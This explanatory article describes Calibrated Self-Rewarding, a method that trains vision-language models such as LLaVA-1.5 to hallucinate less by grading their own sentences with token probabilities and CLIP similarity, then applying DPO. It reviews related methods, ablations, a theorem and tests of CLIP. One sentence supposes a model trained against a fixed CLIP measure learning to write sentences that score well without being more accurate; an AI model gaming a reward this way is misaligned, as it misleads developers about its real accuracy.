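# Calibrated Self-Rewarding (CSR): reducing hallucination in vision-language models

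## Hallucination, preference training and models that grade themselves

Calibrated Self-Rewarding (CSR) is a method for training vision-language models, which answer in text about images, to hallucinate less. A hallucination is text that contradicts the image, most often by naming an object that is not there. Zhou, Fan and colleagues introduced CSR in May 2024 in *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models*, a project led by the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. The model writes several answers about an image and grades them by combining its own confidence with a separate score of how well each sentence fits the image. It then trains on the contrast between its best and worst answers. "Calibrated" here means that the image score corrects the model's own grade, not that the model's stated probabilities are accurate.

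### How a vision-language model reads a picture

Most experiments with CSR start from LLaVA-1.5, an open model with three parts. Liu, Li and colleagues took its image encoder from CLIP (*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023). CLIP is a pair of networks that map pictures and texts into one space, where a picture lies close to a text that describes it. The encoder cuts a 336-by-336-pixel image into 576 patches of 14 by 14 pixels and turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers). A small two-layer network, the projection layer, then converts these vectors into the format the language model uses for words. The original LLaVA did this with a single matrix multiplication (*Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023). The third part is the language model, Vicuna, with 7 or 13 billion parameters. It processes the converted patches as if they were words, along with the user's question,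 and writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each token's probability depends on the image, the question and the text so far. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the encoder has 24 layers and the language model 32, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026).

Training joins the parts in two stages. The first uses about 558,000 image-text pairs to train the projection layer to produce vectors that the language model can use. The second uses 665,000 examples of instructions and answers to train the whole system to respond to users. GPT-4 wrote many of these examples for the original LLaVA, working from captions and object positions without seeing the images. If it filled out an answer with plausible detail, training on that answer would have taught the model to do the same.

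*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) measured how often five models made such errors when captioning photographs from COCO, a collection in which people have labelled 80 kinds of object. The original LLaVA named at least one absent object in 32.7% of its captions when asked for a short caption. When asked for a brief description, it wrote captions about 40% longer, and the figure rose to 62.7%.

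The objects that LLaVA wrongly named were usually ones that often appear with the objects actually in the picture. In pictures with a dining table, an average of 56% of the wrongly named objects were among the ten kinds that appear most often with dining tables in COCO, although ten is only an eighth of the 80 kinds. This is a correlation, and it concerns an older model than LLaVA-1.5, but it fits the simple explanation that the language model has learned that chairs go with tables and writes "chairs" whether or not the patches show any.

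In an earlier paper from the group behind CSR, *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion. They give the example of a model that mentions sky when shown a picture of grass because the two often appeared together in training. They also found that hallucinated objects tend to come late in a description and that the model tends to have given them a low probability. A model's confidence therefore carries at least some information about its errors.

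In the CSR paper, Zhou, Fan and colleagues attribute hallucination to a misalignment between image and text. They say the model favors what its language training makes likely and neglects the image, sometimes even when the encoder represents the image well. They call this a "potential reason", based on earlier analyses of hallucination.

### Preference pairs and DPO

Instruction training shows a model answers to copy but none to avoid. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, think this is why hallucination persists. Preference training shows the model both kinds of answer. It uses preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same image and prompt, one preferred and one dispreferred.

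The usual way to train on such pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO), which comes from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Training lowers this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w)-h(y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

Here x is the prompt (an image with a question), y_w is the preferred answer and y_l is the dispreferred one. 𝔼 is the average over 𝒟, the collection of pairs. π_θ(y|x) is the probability of answer y under the model in training, which has parameters θ, and π_ref(y|x) is its probability under the reference model, a frozen copy from before training. The term h(y) is the logarithm of π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x), so it is positive when training has made the answer more likely. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The positive number β, written as α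 in the CSR paper, sets how strongly training keeps the model near the reference model.

At the start the two models are identical, so both fractions equal 1 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the other, the loss falls to about 0.626 with β at 0.1. Each step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the dispreferred one, with a stronger push on pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

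The formula lets developers skip the separate reward model used in the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. That method first trains the reward model on human comparisons, then trains the language model to earn high rewards without drifting far from where it began. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution to the second step: the best model gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β), where r is the reward. Solving for r and substituting the result into a standard model of how people choose between two options eliminates the reward model and leaves the loss above.

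The loss does not measure whether the preferred answer is true. All information about truth must come from the preference pairs, so the results of training depend heavily on who or what chose them.

Yu and colleagues had human annotators correct answers to 1,400 prompts by rewriting the passages that contradicted the image, on average 2.65 passages in an answer of 64 words. The original answer and its corrected version form a preference pair. Since the two differ only where the error was, the model is unlikely to learn something irrelevant, such as a preference for certain words. Ranking two long, different answers doesn't give this protection, and annotators often cannot agree on the ranking.

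In *Silkie*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2023) used a stronger model instead of people to judge answers. For each of about 80,000 instructions, they drew four models at random from a pool of twelve and had GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision-language model at the time, rate each model's answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics. In each pair of answers, the one with the higher average rating was preferred. GPT-4V agreed with human annotators on 83.1% of a sample of 100 comparisons. But GPT-4V was also one of the twelve models, and it rated its own answers 4.70 on average, compared with 3.98 for the runner-up. Its answers may well have been the best, but Li and colleagues warn that it may be biased towards its own style.

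*Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning* (2024), by Zhou, Yao and others, introduces POVID, a method that generates the bad answers used in preference training. It takes a correct answer as the preferred one and has GPT-4 insert plausible hallucinations to make the dispreferred one. It also adds noise to the image, so that the model being trained relies on patterns it has already learned rather than on the image, and produces errors of its own.

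"Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models" raises two objections to all of these methods: human annotation and calls to GPT-4 are expensive, and the preference pairs do not reflect the preferences of the model being trained. That model may distinguish the good answer from the bad one too easily to learn much. Neither objection would apply if the model could produce and grade its own pairs.

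### Self-Rewarding Language Models

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, January 2024) had shown how to do this for text, starting with Llama 2 70B, an open language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters.

1. Train the model on seed data: 3,200 instructions with answers that people wrote, and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. Each grading example has a short justification and a score, and its scores agree with a human ranking.
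2. Generate new prompts. A separate, fixed model did this in the main experiments.
3. Have the model in training write four candidate answers to each new prompt.
4. Have the same model grade each answer from 0 to 5, with a point each for qualities such as relevance and completeness. It grades three times, and the average counts.
5. Pair the answer with the highest grade with the one with the lowest, and discard the prompt if the grades are equal.
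6. Train on the pairs with DPO, then go back to step 2 with the new model.

The first round of self-grading produced 3,964 preference pairs and the second 6,942. On AlpacaEval 2, a test in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the model won 9.94% of comparisons after the seed training, 15.38% after one round of DPO and 20.44% after two. Longer answers may explain part of this gain, because the average length more than doubled over the same period and judges tend to favour long answers. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also saw little improvement in mathematics and logical reasoning, and concluded that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has.

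The model also became a better judge, as measured by how often it put two answers in the same order as human raters did. Agreement was 65.1% for a model trained only on the ordinary instructions, 78.7% with the grading examples added, and 80.4% and then 81.7% after the two rounds of self-rewarding. Self-rewarding therefore improved the judge by 3 points without new human data, compared with more than 13 points from the grading examples, which rest on human rankings.

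### What self-grading leaves out

A model that grades its own work has no outside check on the grades, and smaller models grade badly. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of grading answers with the same 7-billion-parameter model. The first asks the model for a judgment, as Yuan and colleagues did. The second calculates a grade from how much training raised each answer's probability relative to the reference model. The two methods disagreed on about half of the pairs, as often as expected by chance.

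Why does self-rewarding work at all, then? Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer a mathematical answer. They study a simple grade, the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives to its own answer. (The language part of CSR's reward is also a probability of this kind.) What they prove is that repeated rounds make the model consistent with itself, in the sense that on most prompts it comes to put nearly all its probability on one favourite answer. The share of prompts on which the favourite still gets a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most of the order of

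$$\frac{1}{\gamma\,\delta\sqrt{n}}\left[\sqrt{1/c}+\sqrt{\kappa_0\,/\,(1+\sqrt{nc})^{T-1}}\,\right]$$

where n is the number of pairs per round and T the number of rounds. κ₀ measures how unsure the starting model is: it is the average, over prompts, of 1 divided by the probability of the favourite answer. The other two symbols carry assumptions. The favourite must have a probability of at least c on every prompt and in every round, and it must lead the runner-up by a margin of at least γ in log-probability. Fu and colleagues assume further that β is small and that the ideal solution to the training problem is one that the model can represent.

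The second term in the brackets shrinks quickly as T grows, but extra rounds can at best halve the expression in the brackets. This is because c applies to the starting model too, so κ₀ cannot be larger than 1/c and the second term is never larger than the first. This limit weakens Fu and colleagues' explanation that many rounds succeed where one fails because the second term shrinks. The result is better evidence about where the process ends up than about how much each round contributes.

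The theorem doesn't depend on whether the favourite answer is correct. The early rounds, as Fu and colleagues put it, "are not aimed at fitting an external true preference". Their paper covers only text, but the consequence for images follows from the DPO solution above. If the reward r is the model's own log-probability and the reference is the current model, the next model gives each answer a probability proportional to its old probability raised to the power 1 + 1/β. This shifts probability from unlikely answers to likely ones without using any new information about the image.

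Suppose a model mentions chairs at a dining table 60% of the time, whether or not the photograph shows any. With β set to 1 to keep the arithmetic simple, one round raises this to 69%, a second to 84% and a third to 96%. The model is now very consistent, but it is almost always wrong about chairs when the photograph has none.

Real models make some use of the image. If hallucinated objects tend to have low probabilities, as the group's 2023 paper found, then a grade based on probability will penalize some of them, and plain self-rewarding should help somewhat. It can strengthen the model's existing use of the image, but where language habits outweigh the image, it will strengthen those habits instead. The CSR paper raises this concern because misalignment affects both how the model writes answers and how it grades them.

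Yao's group has also studied unreliable self-grades in text-only models. In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) began by running a self-rewarding loop on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They derived the grades from the model's probabilities because small models judge poorly when asked. Average accuracy on five sets of questions fell from 49.35% to 48.00% after one round and 40.08% after two.

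CREAM has the current model and its predecessor from the previous round rank the same five answers. The more closely the two rankings agree, on average over the prompts, the more weight the training gives to the pairs. The remaining weight goes to the same pairs in reverse order, so when agreement is poor the two orderings largely cancel and the model learns little from doubtful grades. The Llama 2 model finished at 50.51% with CREAM, compared with 59.35% when a separate reward model, helped by the correct answers to the training questions, did the grading in the same loop. On the stronger Llama 3, CREAM did slightly better than the separate reward model, at 83.37% against 82.12%.

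CREAM detects grades that change from one round to the next, so it would miss a bias that both versions of a model share. If both favor descriptions that put chairs around a table, their rankings agree, and the preference pair that rewards mentioning chairs absent from the image keeps its full weight.

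## How CSR grades its own answers and trains on them

To catch a shared bias of this kind, CSR adds a check from outside the language model, using the CLIP encoders. CSR grades every sentence by combining a language score and an image score. It uses these grades first to guide the writing of candidate answers and then to choose the two that form the preference pair.

### The reward for one sentence

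The language score is the probability that the model gives to the whole sentence:

$$R_T(s)=\prod_{o=1}^{N} P(r_o \mid x, r_1,\dots,r_{o-1})$$

Here, s is the sentence, N is its number of tokens, r_o is the token at position o, and x is the prompt, as in the DPO loss. Each factor is the probability of one token given the prompt and the tokens before it.

The language score measures how likely the model was to generate the sentence. Zhou and colleagues call it the instruction-following score and treat a high value as a sign that the sentence follows the instruction well, which is a generous reading. The score also falls with every added token, so it favors short sentences, other things being equal. A sentence of 10 tokens that each have a probability of 0.8 scores 0.107, and one of 20 such tokens scores 0.012.

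The image score comes from CLIP:

$$R_I(s)=\max\big(100\cdot\cos(\mathcal{F}_I(x_v),\,\mathcal{F}_T(s)),\;0\big)$$

CLIP's image encoder turns the image x_v into the vector ℱ_I(x_v), and its text encoder turns the sentence s into the vector ℱ_T(s). The cosine is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The formula multiplies the cosine by 100 and replaces negative values with 0. Even a fitting caption often has a cosine of only about 0.25, which gives an image score of 25. The formula does not include the user's question, so a sentence that describes the image well but leaves the question unanswered can still score highly.

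The calibrated reward is a weighted sum of the two:

$$R(s)=\lambda\, R_I(s)+(1-\lambda)\,R_T(s)$$

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and Zhou and colleagues set it to 0.9 in their main experiments.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model has written two possible opening sentences about a photograph of a table without chairs. Sentence A mentions chairs and has a language score of 0.02 and an image score of 24. Sentence B describes the bare table and has a language score of 0.0005 and an image score of 26. The model assigns A 40 times the probability of B. But A's reward is 0.9 × 24 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 21.602, while B's is 0.9 × 26 + 0.1 × 0.0005 = 23.400, so B ranks higher.

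### A mismatch of scale

B wins by a wide margin because the two scores have very different ranges. The language score is a probability and cannot exceed 1, so with λ at 0.9 it can shift the reward by at most 0.1. Any difference in image score above about 0.11 therefore determines the ranking. For A to win in the example, λ would have to be below 0.01. Taken literally, the formula ranks sentences by CLIP similarity and uses the model's confidence only to separate near-ties.

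The experiments may have used a different scale from the published formulas, which would give a single ordinary sentence a reward of more than 20. Zhou and colleagues report that rewards rose from 0.4885 in the first round to 0.5066 in the fifth for preferred answers, and from 0.4551 to 0.4799 for dispreferred answers. Leaving out the factor of 100 doesn't obviously explain the difference. Sentences A and B would then receive rewards of 0.218 and 0.234, so an answer with a total near 0.5 could have only about two sentences.

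The test results also changed considerably with λ, which is hard to explain if the image score decided nearly every comparison at all the values tested. It seems likely that the scores were rescaled, but the paper does not describe any rescaling, so how much the model's own confidence contributes to the grades is unclear from the paper alone. *CSR_LLaVA_1.5_13b_1Iteration*, shared by charlesdj on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, includes a sampling script uploaded by Yiyang Zhou, sample_tree.py, which may show whether the scores were rescaled.

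### Writing and pairing the answers

CSR grades sentences instead of whole answers, an idea that Zhou and colleagues took from reward models that grade each step of a solution. They argue that this gives the model more detailed guidance and is more robust. It also suits hallucination, since one false sentence may barely change the grade of a long and otherwise accurate description. For each prompt, CSR proceeds as follows:

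1. The model writes several candidate first sentences, each ending at a full stop.
2. CSR calculates the calibrated reward of each candidate.
3. It keeps the k candidates with the highest rewards and the k with the lowest, and drops those in between.
4. The model continues each remaining candidate with several possible next sentences. CSR grades and selects again, and this repeats until the answers are complete.
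5. CSR adds up the rewards of the sentences in each answer. The answer with the highest total becomes the preferred one, and the answer with the lowest total becomes the dispreferred one.

CSR keeps the worst candidates as well as the best because training needs both a bad answer and a good one. If it kept only the best sentences at each step, even the lowest-ranked answer would consist of sentences that had scored well. Keeping low-scoring sentences also lets an early error stay in the text and influence what the model writes next, as it would in ordinary use.

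As the paper describes it, step 3 selects answers using only the reward of the newest sentence, and the total reward is used only at the end. Step 3 can therefore drop a promising answer because of one middling sentence, or keep a poor one because its latest sentence scored well.

The search uses a form of beam search, which extends several partial texts in parallel. Up to five partial answers enter each step, and each search returns five continuations. The paper gives no value for k. Ordinary beam search tends to produce near-copies, so Zhou and colleagues split the beams into five groups and penalize a group for choosing a token that another group has already chosen at the same position. The penalty subtracts 3.0 from the token's log-probability, which divides its probability by about 20. This makes the candidates more varied, but it also gives some of them wording the model would rarely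 choose on its own.

A new sentence can have at most 74 tokens because CLIP's text encoder accepts only short texts. The rule for ending a sentence is also crude. A search that stops at every full stop would cut a sentence in one of the paper's captions after "Co." in "Polperro Tram Co. bus".

Adding up the rewards in step 5 favours answers with more sentences, because no sentence can have a negative reward and an extra one can therefore never lower the total. Ignoring the tiny language scores, four sentences with an image score of 25 each total 90 points at λ = 0.9. Five sentences with an image score of 21 each total 94.5, although each fits the image less well. The longer answer would become the preferred one, and DPO would train the model towards it. Dividing the total by the number of sentences would remove this bias. The published formula does not do this, but the code might, since the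 reported rewards are small.

### Training in rounds

Once every prompt has a pair, CSR trains the model on the pairs with DPO. The reference model is the model from the end of the previous round, or the base model in the first round. The β term in the DPO loss therefore limits how far the model moves within one round. Because the reference model is replaced each round, the model can still drift further from the base model with each round.

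Zhou and colleagues randomly drew about 13,000 images and prompts from the detailed description and complex reasoning parts of LLaVA-150k, the instruction data made for the original LLaVA. The exact number may be slightly lower, because the data file that charlesdj shares has "12k" in its name. Every round uses the same images and prompts, but the answers are new because the model has changed.

The main experiments run for three rounds, and an appendix reports two more for the LLaVA models. Training uses LoRA, which saves memory by freezing the model's weights and training a small set of added ones. Everything runs on one A100 data-center graphics chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Fine-tuning takes roughly 3.5 hours for the 7-billion-parameter model and 5 hours for the 13-billion-parameter one. The paper gives no separate figure for writing and grading the candidates, which could well take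 longer than the training because the model writes many sentences for each one that ends up in a pair.

The search in CSR takes more computation than sampling two answers and comparing them. Reusing the prompts saves the work of writing new ones, but later rounds cannot correct errors that appear only with kinds of images or questions missing from those prompts.

### Are self-written pairs better?

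Zhou and colleagues tested whether the answers in pairs from other sources are too easy to tell apart, using 500 samples from the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. The CSR procedure supplied a preferred and a dispreferred answer for each sample. They then had GPT-4 turn the preferred answer into a second dispreferred one by adding or changing objects, attributes and relationships. They told GPT-4 to keep the format and order of the original and to make the errors hard to notice.

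Based on the probability LLaVA gave each answer, its own dispreferred answers were easier to confuse with the preferred ones than GPT-4's versions were. Zhou and colleagues conclude this "partially supports" their view that errors written by another model are less effective for training.

The support is partial. The comparison measured probabilities and involved no training on either kind of pair, so it cannot show which kind is more useful for training. The result is also roughly what one would expect from the design, because LLaVA's own answers came from a search through its own probabilities, while GPT-4's edits inserted words that LLaVA had not chosen. A model will often assign lower probability to text from another writer, whether or not the text is false.

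DPO also doesn't compare these probabilities directly. Its loss depends on how far training has shifted them, so every pair has the same loss at the start of a round, no matter how far apart the probabilities of its two answers are. Easily separated pairs could still do harm later. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Dynamics-Aware Preference Optimization for Vision-Language Models* that trivially wrong dispreferred answers destabilize training because they keep pushing the model in unhelpful directions even when their loss is negligible. This gives CSR's argument some support, but an answer to which LLaVA assigns a low probability need not be trivially wrong, and GPT-4 was instructed to avoid obvious errors.

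LLaVA's own pairs may also be hard to tell apart because the two answers are about equally accurate. If GPT-4 followed its instructions, its version contains a deliberate error, whereas CSR's dispreferred answer is only the one with the lowest reward and may be entirely true. The reward gap between the two answers fell from 0.033 in the first round to 0.025 in the second, and then stayed near 0.026. Zhou and colleagues think closer pairs are better for training because they are harder. But as the gap narrows, errors in the CLIP score are more likely to put the two answers in the wrong order.

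A better argument for self-written pairs is that preferred answers from a stronger model can contain details that the model in training can't perceive, so training on them teaches it to guess. Chen, Yang and colleagues point this out in *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*. A model's own answers avoid some of this problem, though they can also contain guesses. The 500 samples are not evidence for or against this argument, because LLaVA wrote the preferred answer in both cases.

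### How much of the reward comes from the model itself?

CSR keeps the cycle of writing, grading and training from Self-Rewarding Language Models, but changes most of the parts.

| | Yuan and colleagues | CSR |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the grade | A written judgment by the model, from 0 to 5 | Token probabilities and CLIP similarity |
| Unit that gets a grade | The whole answer | Each sentence, then the sum |
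| Candidate answers | Four random samples | A sentence-by-sentence search |
| Prompts | New in each round | The same in each round |
| Added human data | Seed answers and ranked examples for grading | None |
| Change in the grader | The judge changes with the model | The language score changes, CLIP stays fixed |

CSR doesn't use a judging prompt, which makes sense for models as small as LLaVA-1.5 but narrows what the grade covers. The prompt that Yuan and colleagues used rewards relevance, completeness, usefulness, clarity and expertise. Of these, CSR directly measures only relevance, and only to the image. This matters most for the complex-reasoning prompts, where a good answer may have to go beyond what is visible.

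Because CLIP stays fixed, it cannot pick up the growing biases of the model in training, but it also cannot get better at judging answers over the rounds, as the Llama 2 model did. A model that trains repeatedly against one fixed measure may also learn to write sentences that score well on it without being more accurate.

Zhou and colleagues also built a plain self-rewarding method for comparison. LLaVA writes two answers to each prompt and is then asked which is better, replying only "response 1" or "response 2". This is simpler than Yuan and colleagues' procedure and omits the training in how to grade. If CSR outperforms this version, part of the advantage could come from CSR's larger search or LLaVA's weakness as a judge rather than from the image score.

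The word "self" applies fully to the answers, since the model writes both answers in every pair. It applies less fully to the prompts, which come from a collection that GPT-4 helped write, although CSR ignores GPT-4's answers. In *Beyond Human Data*, Tan, Cao and colleagues make a similar but broader complaint that methods that train multimodal models on their own output still need data annotated by people or GPT.

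The term "self-rewarding" only partly fits the grading. Zhou and colleagues score answers with a CLIP model whose image encoder matches LLaVA's, but LLaVA has no access to CLIP's text encoder when writing an answer. That encoder was trained on large numbers of image-text pairs to match descriptions with pictures. The two systems also use the image encoder's output differently. CLIP compares a sentence with a single vector for the whole image, while LLaVA's language model receives a separate vector for each patch.

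CLIP's text encoder can therefore help catch errors that come from LLaVA's learned language patterns. But if the image encoder they share misses a detail entirely, the scorer can't detect it any better than LLaVA can. If the formula is taken literally, with λ at 0.9, nearly all of the grade comes from this partly external scorer, so CSR is closer to training with a small, frozen reward model than its name suggests.

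## What the image score adds and how far CLIP can be trusted

To measure what each score contributes, Zhou and colleagues ran CSR with the language score alone, with the image score alone and with both. They compared the resulting models by their average over ten benchmarks, on a scale from 0 to 100 where higher is better.

| | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 66.61 | 68.08 |
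| Language score alone | 68.46 | 68.12 |
| Image score alone | 67.49 | 69.23 |
| Both scores | 72.39 | 71.95 |

The language and image scores seem to help much more together than separately. On the smaller model, the language score alone adds 1.85 points and the image score alone adds 0.88, but using both adds 5.78. On the larger model, the gains are 0.04, 1.15 and 3.87 respectively.

Zhou and colleagues also varied λ, the weight of the image score, training the 7-billion-parameter model for three rounds at each value. The clearest effect was on CHAIR_S, the share of captions that name at least one absent object. The base model's CHAIR_S is 48.8%. The averages in the middle three rows below are calculated from the paper's benchmark results, as in the first table.

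| λ | CHAIR_S | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (language score alone) | not given | 68.46 |
| 0.1 | 40.8% | 69.31 |
| 0.5 | 28.2% | 70.77 |
| 0.9 | 21.0% | 72.09 |
| 1 (image score alone) | not given | 67.49 |

The average rises by 2.8 points between λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.9, and about 2 of those points come from CHAIR. So giving the image score more weight mainly reduces how often the model names absent objects in captions. The paper doesn't report caption length at each λ, so some of the improvement could come from shorter captions.

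### A puzzle in the results

The average rises steadily up to λ = 0.9, then drops by 4.6 points at λ = 1, where only the image score is used. The published formula doesn't explain this drop. At λ = 0.9 it already ranks sentences almost entirely by CLIP similarity, so the image score alone should produce nearly the same preference pairs and nearly the same model.

The experiments probably rescaled the two scores, which would explain the gradual rise but not the sudden drop. A difference in the number of rounds wouldn't explain the drop either, because full CSR already averages 71.02 on the smaller model after one round, well above its average with either score alone. The comparison is still uneven, since the 72.39 in the first table matches the smaller model's results after five rounds, the 71.95 matches the larger model's after three, and the paper doesn't say how many rounds the single-score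 versions had.

One possible explanation is that the language score filters out strange sentences. CSR's search pushes the model towards wording it would rarely produce, and CLIP may give a high score to an awkward sentence that happens to list the right objects. If the experiments used the logarithm of the probability, even a small weight on the language score would reject very unlikely sentences. This is a guess that the paper does not test.

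The single-score versions also look oddly weak, because the plain self-rewarding baseline beats both of them on both models without an image score or a sentence-by-sentence search. In that baseline, LLaVA picks the better of two answers. It averages 70.27 on the smaller model and 69.43 on the larger one by the same calculation. Since the paper gives one result per setting, without repeated runs, the λ test is decent evidence that more image weight helps up to 0.9, but the evidence that CSR needs both scores is weaker.

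### What Theorem 5.1 proves

Zhou and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for the image score, in a much simplified setting. An image is a vector x_v and a question is a vector x_t, each made up of a hidden signal and noise. The correct answer is the vector V₁\*x_v + V₂\*x_t plus noise, where the matrices V₁\* and V₂\* determine how much the image and the question matter. The model's answers follow a normal distribution around V₁x_v + V₂x_t, so V₁ and V₂ describe how much the model uses each input.

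In this setting, the language score of an answer y is −‖y − (V₁x_v + V₂x_t)‖², which falls as y moves away from the model's typical answer. The image score measures how well the signal in y lines up with the signal in the image. With λ as the weight of the image score, the answer with the highest reward is

$$y_w=V_1x_v+V_2x_t+\frac{\lambda}{2(1-\lambda)}\,U_1U_1^{\top}x_v$$

The matrix U₁U₁ᵀ extracts the image's signal from its noise. (The paper omits the 2, which doesn't change the conclusion.) The preferred answer is therefore the model's usual answer plus an extra contribution from the image, and training moves the model towards this answer.

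The theorem judges answers by an outcome z = β\*ᵀy_truth, a weighted sum of the entries of the correct answer. The loss L(y) is the error that remains when the best linear formula predicts z from the model's answer. The theorem has two main conditions:

$$\|\beta^{*\top}V_1^{*\top}\beta^*\|\gg\|\beta^{*\top}V_2^{*\top}\beta^*\|,\qquad \|\beta^{*\top}V_1^{\top}\beta^*\|\ll\|\beta^{*\top}V_2^{\top}\beta^*\|$$

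If the correct answer depends far more on the image than on the question, but the model relies far more on the question, then some λ above 0 gives a lower expected loss after the next round than λ = 0 does. This also requires that the model can represent the ideal solution to the training problem.

The paper's theorem states this with the meaning of λ reversed. The definition shortly before the theorem multiplies the image score by λ, but in the theorem λ = 1 means that the image score isn't used, and the proof gives the image score a weight of 1 − λ. In the experiments, λ = 0.9 puts a large weight on the image score, which a reader applying the theorem's meaning would mistake for a small one.

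To illustrate this result, suppose the image x_v and the question x_t are independent random numbers with variance 1. The correct answer is x_v, but the model ignores the image and answers x_t. CSR's preferred answer is then c·x_v + x_t, with c = λ/(2(1 − λ)), and the loss is 1/(1 + c²). The loss falls from 1 at λ = 0 to 0.80 at λ = 0.5 and about 0.05 at λ = 0.9, and it approaches 0 as λ approaches 1.

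In this example, the best choice is to rely almost entirely on the image score, an approach that gave the smallest gain on the real 7-billion-parameter model. The theorem proves only that a helpful weight exists. It doesn't identify that weight or explain why combining the scores helps so much.

The proof also assumes most of what a skeptic would question. It works through the case V₁ = 0, in which the model ignores the image completely, and assumes that CLIP reads the image's signal perfectly. In the example, if CLIP's reading had a correlation of only 0.5 with x_v, the loss could not fall below 0.75, however large λ was. And if the model already answered x_v correctly, adding CLIP's faulty reading would make its answers worse. Whether the image score helps therefore depends on how CLIP's errors compare with the model's own.

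### Can CLIP recognize a hallucination?

In *CLIP-DPO*, Ouali, Bulat and colleagues (2024) tested CLIP on false captions to which the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 had assigned a higher probability than to the originals. They had GPT-4 write three false versions of each of 1,000 detailed captions: one with an added object, one with a changed attribute, such as a dog's color, and one with a changed relationship, such as a dog sitting instead of standing. Keeping only the versions that LLaVA-1.5 rated more probable left 61 captions with added objects, 76 with changed attributes and 119 with changed relationships.

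CLIP detects added objects much more reliably than some other errors. It scored the original caption above the false version in 83% of cases with added objects, but in only 59% of cases for the type of error with its lowest result. Guessing would give 50%, and with so few captions, 59% is hard to distinguish from guessing.

This selection makes the test relevant to CSR because it covers the cases where the language score gives the wrong order. But it leaves out the errors that CLIP would introduce in pairs the language score already ranks correctly. LLaVA preferred the original to the version with an added object in about 94% of the 1,000 pairs. If CLIP were right in 83% of all the pairs, ranking by CLIP alone would get 170 wrong, compared with 61 for LLaVA's probabilities.

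LLaVA's 94% probably overstates its accuracy, since GPT-4 wrote the false captions. Still, the comparison is a reason to combine the scores instead of relying almost entirely on CLIP. But Ouali and colleagues then built preference pairs by CLIP ranking without a language score, and they report that DPO on these pairs reduced hallucination in LLaVA-1.5. They also discarded captions that had low CLIP scores or were long, since CLIP scores long captions less precisely.

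In *Seeing is Believing*, Deng, Chen and Hooi (2024) compared the two scores on model-written sentences, which are closer to what CSR grades. They had LLaVA-1.5 and two other models describe 1,000 COCO photographs and 1,000 photographs with less familiar objects, and marked each sentence that named an absent object. CLIP similarity generally separated these sentences from the others better than the model's probability did, even after they adjusted the probability for sentence length. CLIP's advantage was largest late in a description, where hallucinations are most common and the probability was least informative.

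They then used CLIP while the model was answering, without any training. The model samples three next sentences for each of up to three partial answers, and the method keeps the three best extended answers. The score combines average CLIP similarity, weighted 0.99, with average log-probability. Because it uses averages, extra sentences do not automatically raise the score, unlike in CSR's published formula.

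When Deng and colleagues scored candidate sentences by both CLIP and the model's probability, the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions of COCO photographs that mentioned an absent object fell from 44.7% to 29.7%. With CLIP alone it was 29.5%, and with the probability alone it was 45.1%. On the less familiar photographs, dropping the probability made the result about one point worse. Nearly all of the improvement came from CLIP, in sharp contrast to CSR's ablation. This may be because Deng and colleagues sample sentences the model is already likely to produce, whereas CSR's search penalizes the model's usual wording and may need the language score to remove odd sentences.

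Deng and colleagues also tried the same CLIP encoder that LLaVA-1.5 uses, and still got the figure down to 32.8%. This reduces the concern that CLIP would miss the same things as LLaVA because they share an image encoder. The encoder's output contains at least some of the information needed to catch the errors, but LLaVA doesn't use it.

Despite the improvement, the captions named fewer of the objects in the picture (79.0%, down from 81.3%), and each answer took about 19 seconds instead of 4. CSR does the slow search during training, so its finished model answers at normal speed.

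### A harder test of CLIP

Liu, Ji and colleagues (2024) report much lower figures in *Investigating and Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Pretrained Vision-Language (CLIP) Models*. For each of 1,500 images, they gave CLIP one true caption and 27 altered ones. In 21 of the altered captions, GPT-4 had inserted one to three absent objects, some chosen because they often appear with the objects in the picture. In the other six, it had removed or changed something. The version of CLIP that LLaVA-1.5 uses gave the true caption the highest score for only 23.3% of the images, compared with the 3.6% expected from guessing.

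The 23.3% result is not as bad as it sounds, and it does not contradict the better results above. A model that picked the correct caption in 95% of one-to-one comparisons would rank it above all 27 alternatives only about a quarter of the time, if its errors were independent. CLIP's errors probably aren't independent, so its one-to-one accuracy is likely lower than 95%. The test also counts it as an error when CLIP prefers a caption that merely leaves out an object.

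During the search, CSR picks the best sentences from as many as 25 candidates, so there are many chances for a false sentence to be chosen. The final preference pair, however, only requires the highest-ranked answer to be more accurate than the lowest-ranked one. These two answers usually differ in more than one object, which should make them easier to compare.

Liu and colleagues trace CLIP's weakness to its training. CLIP learns to match an image with its own caption among the captions of other images, which usually describe something different, so it can succeed without accounting for every object. When Liu and colleagues trained the same model further on captions with small errors, it found the true caption 88.8% of the time.

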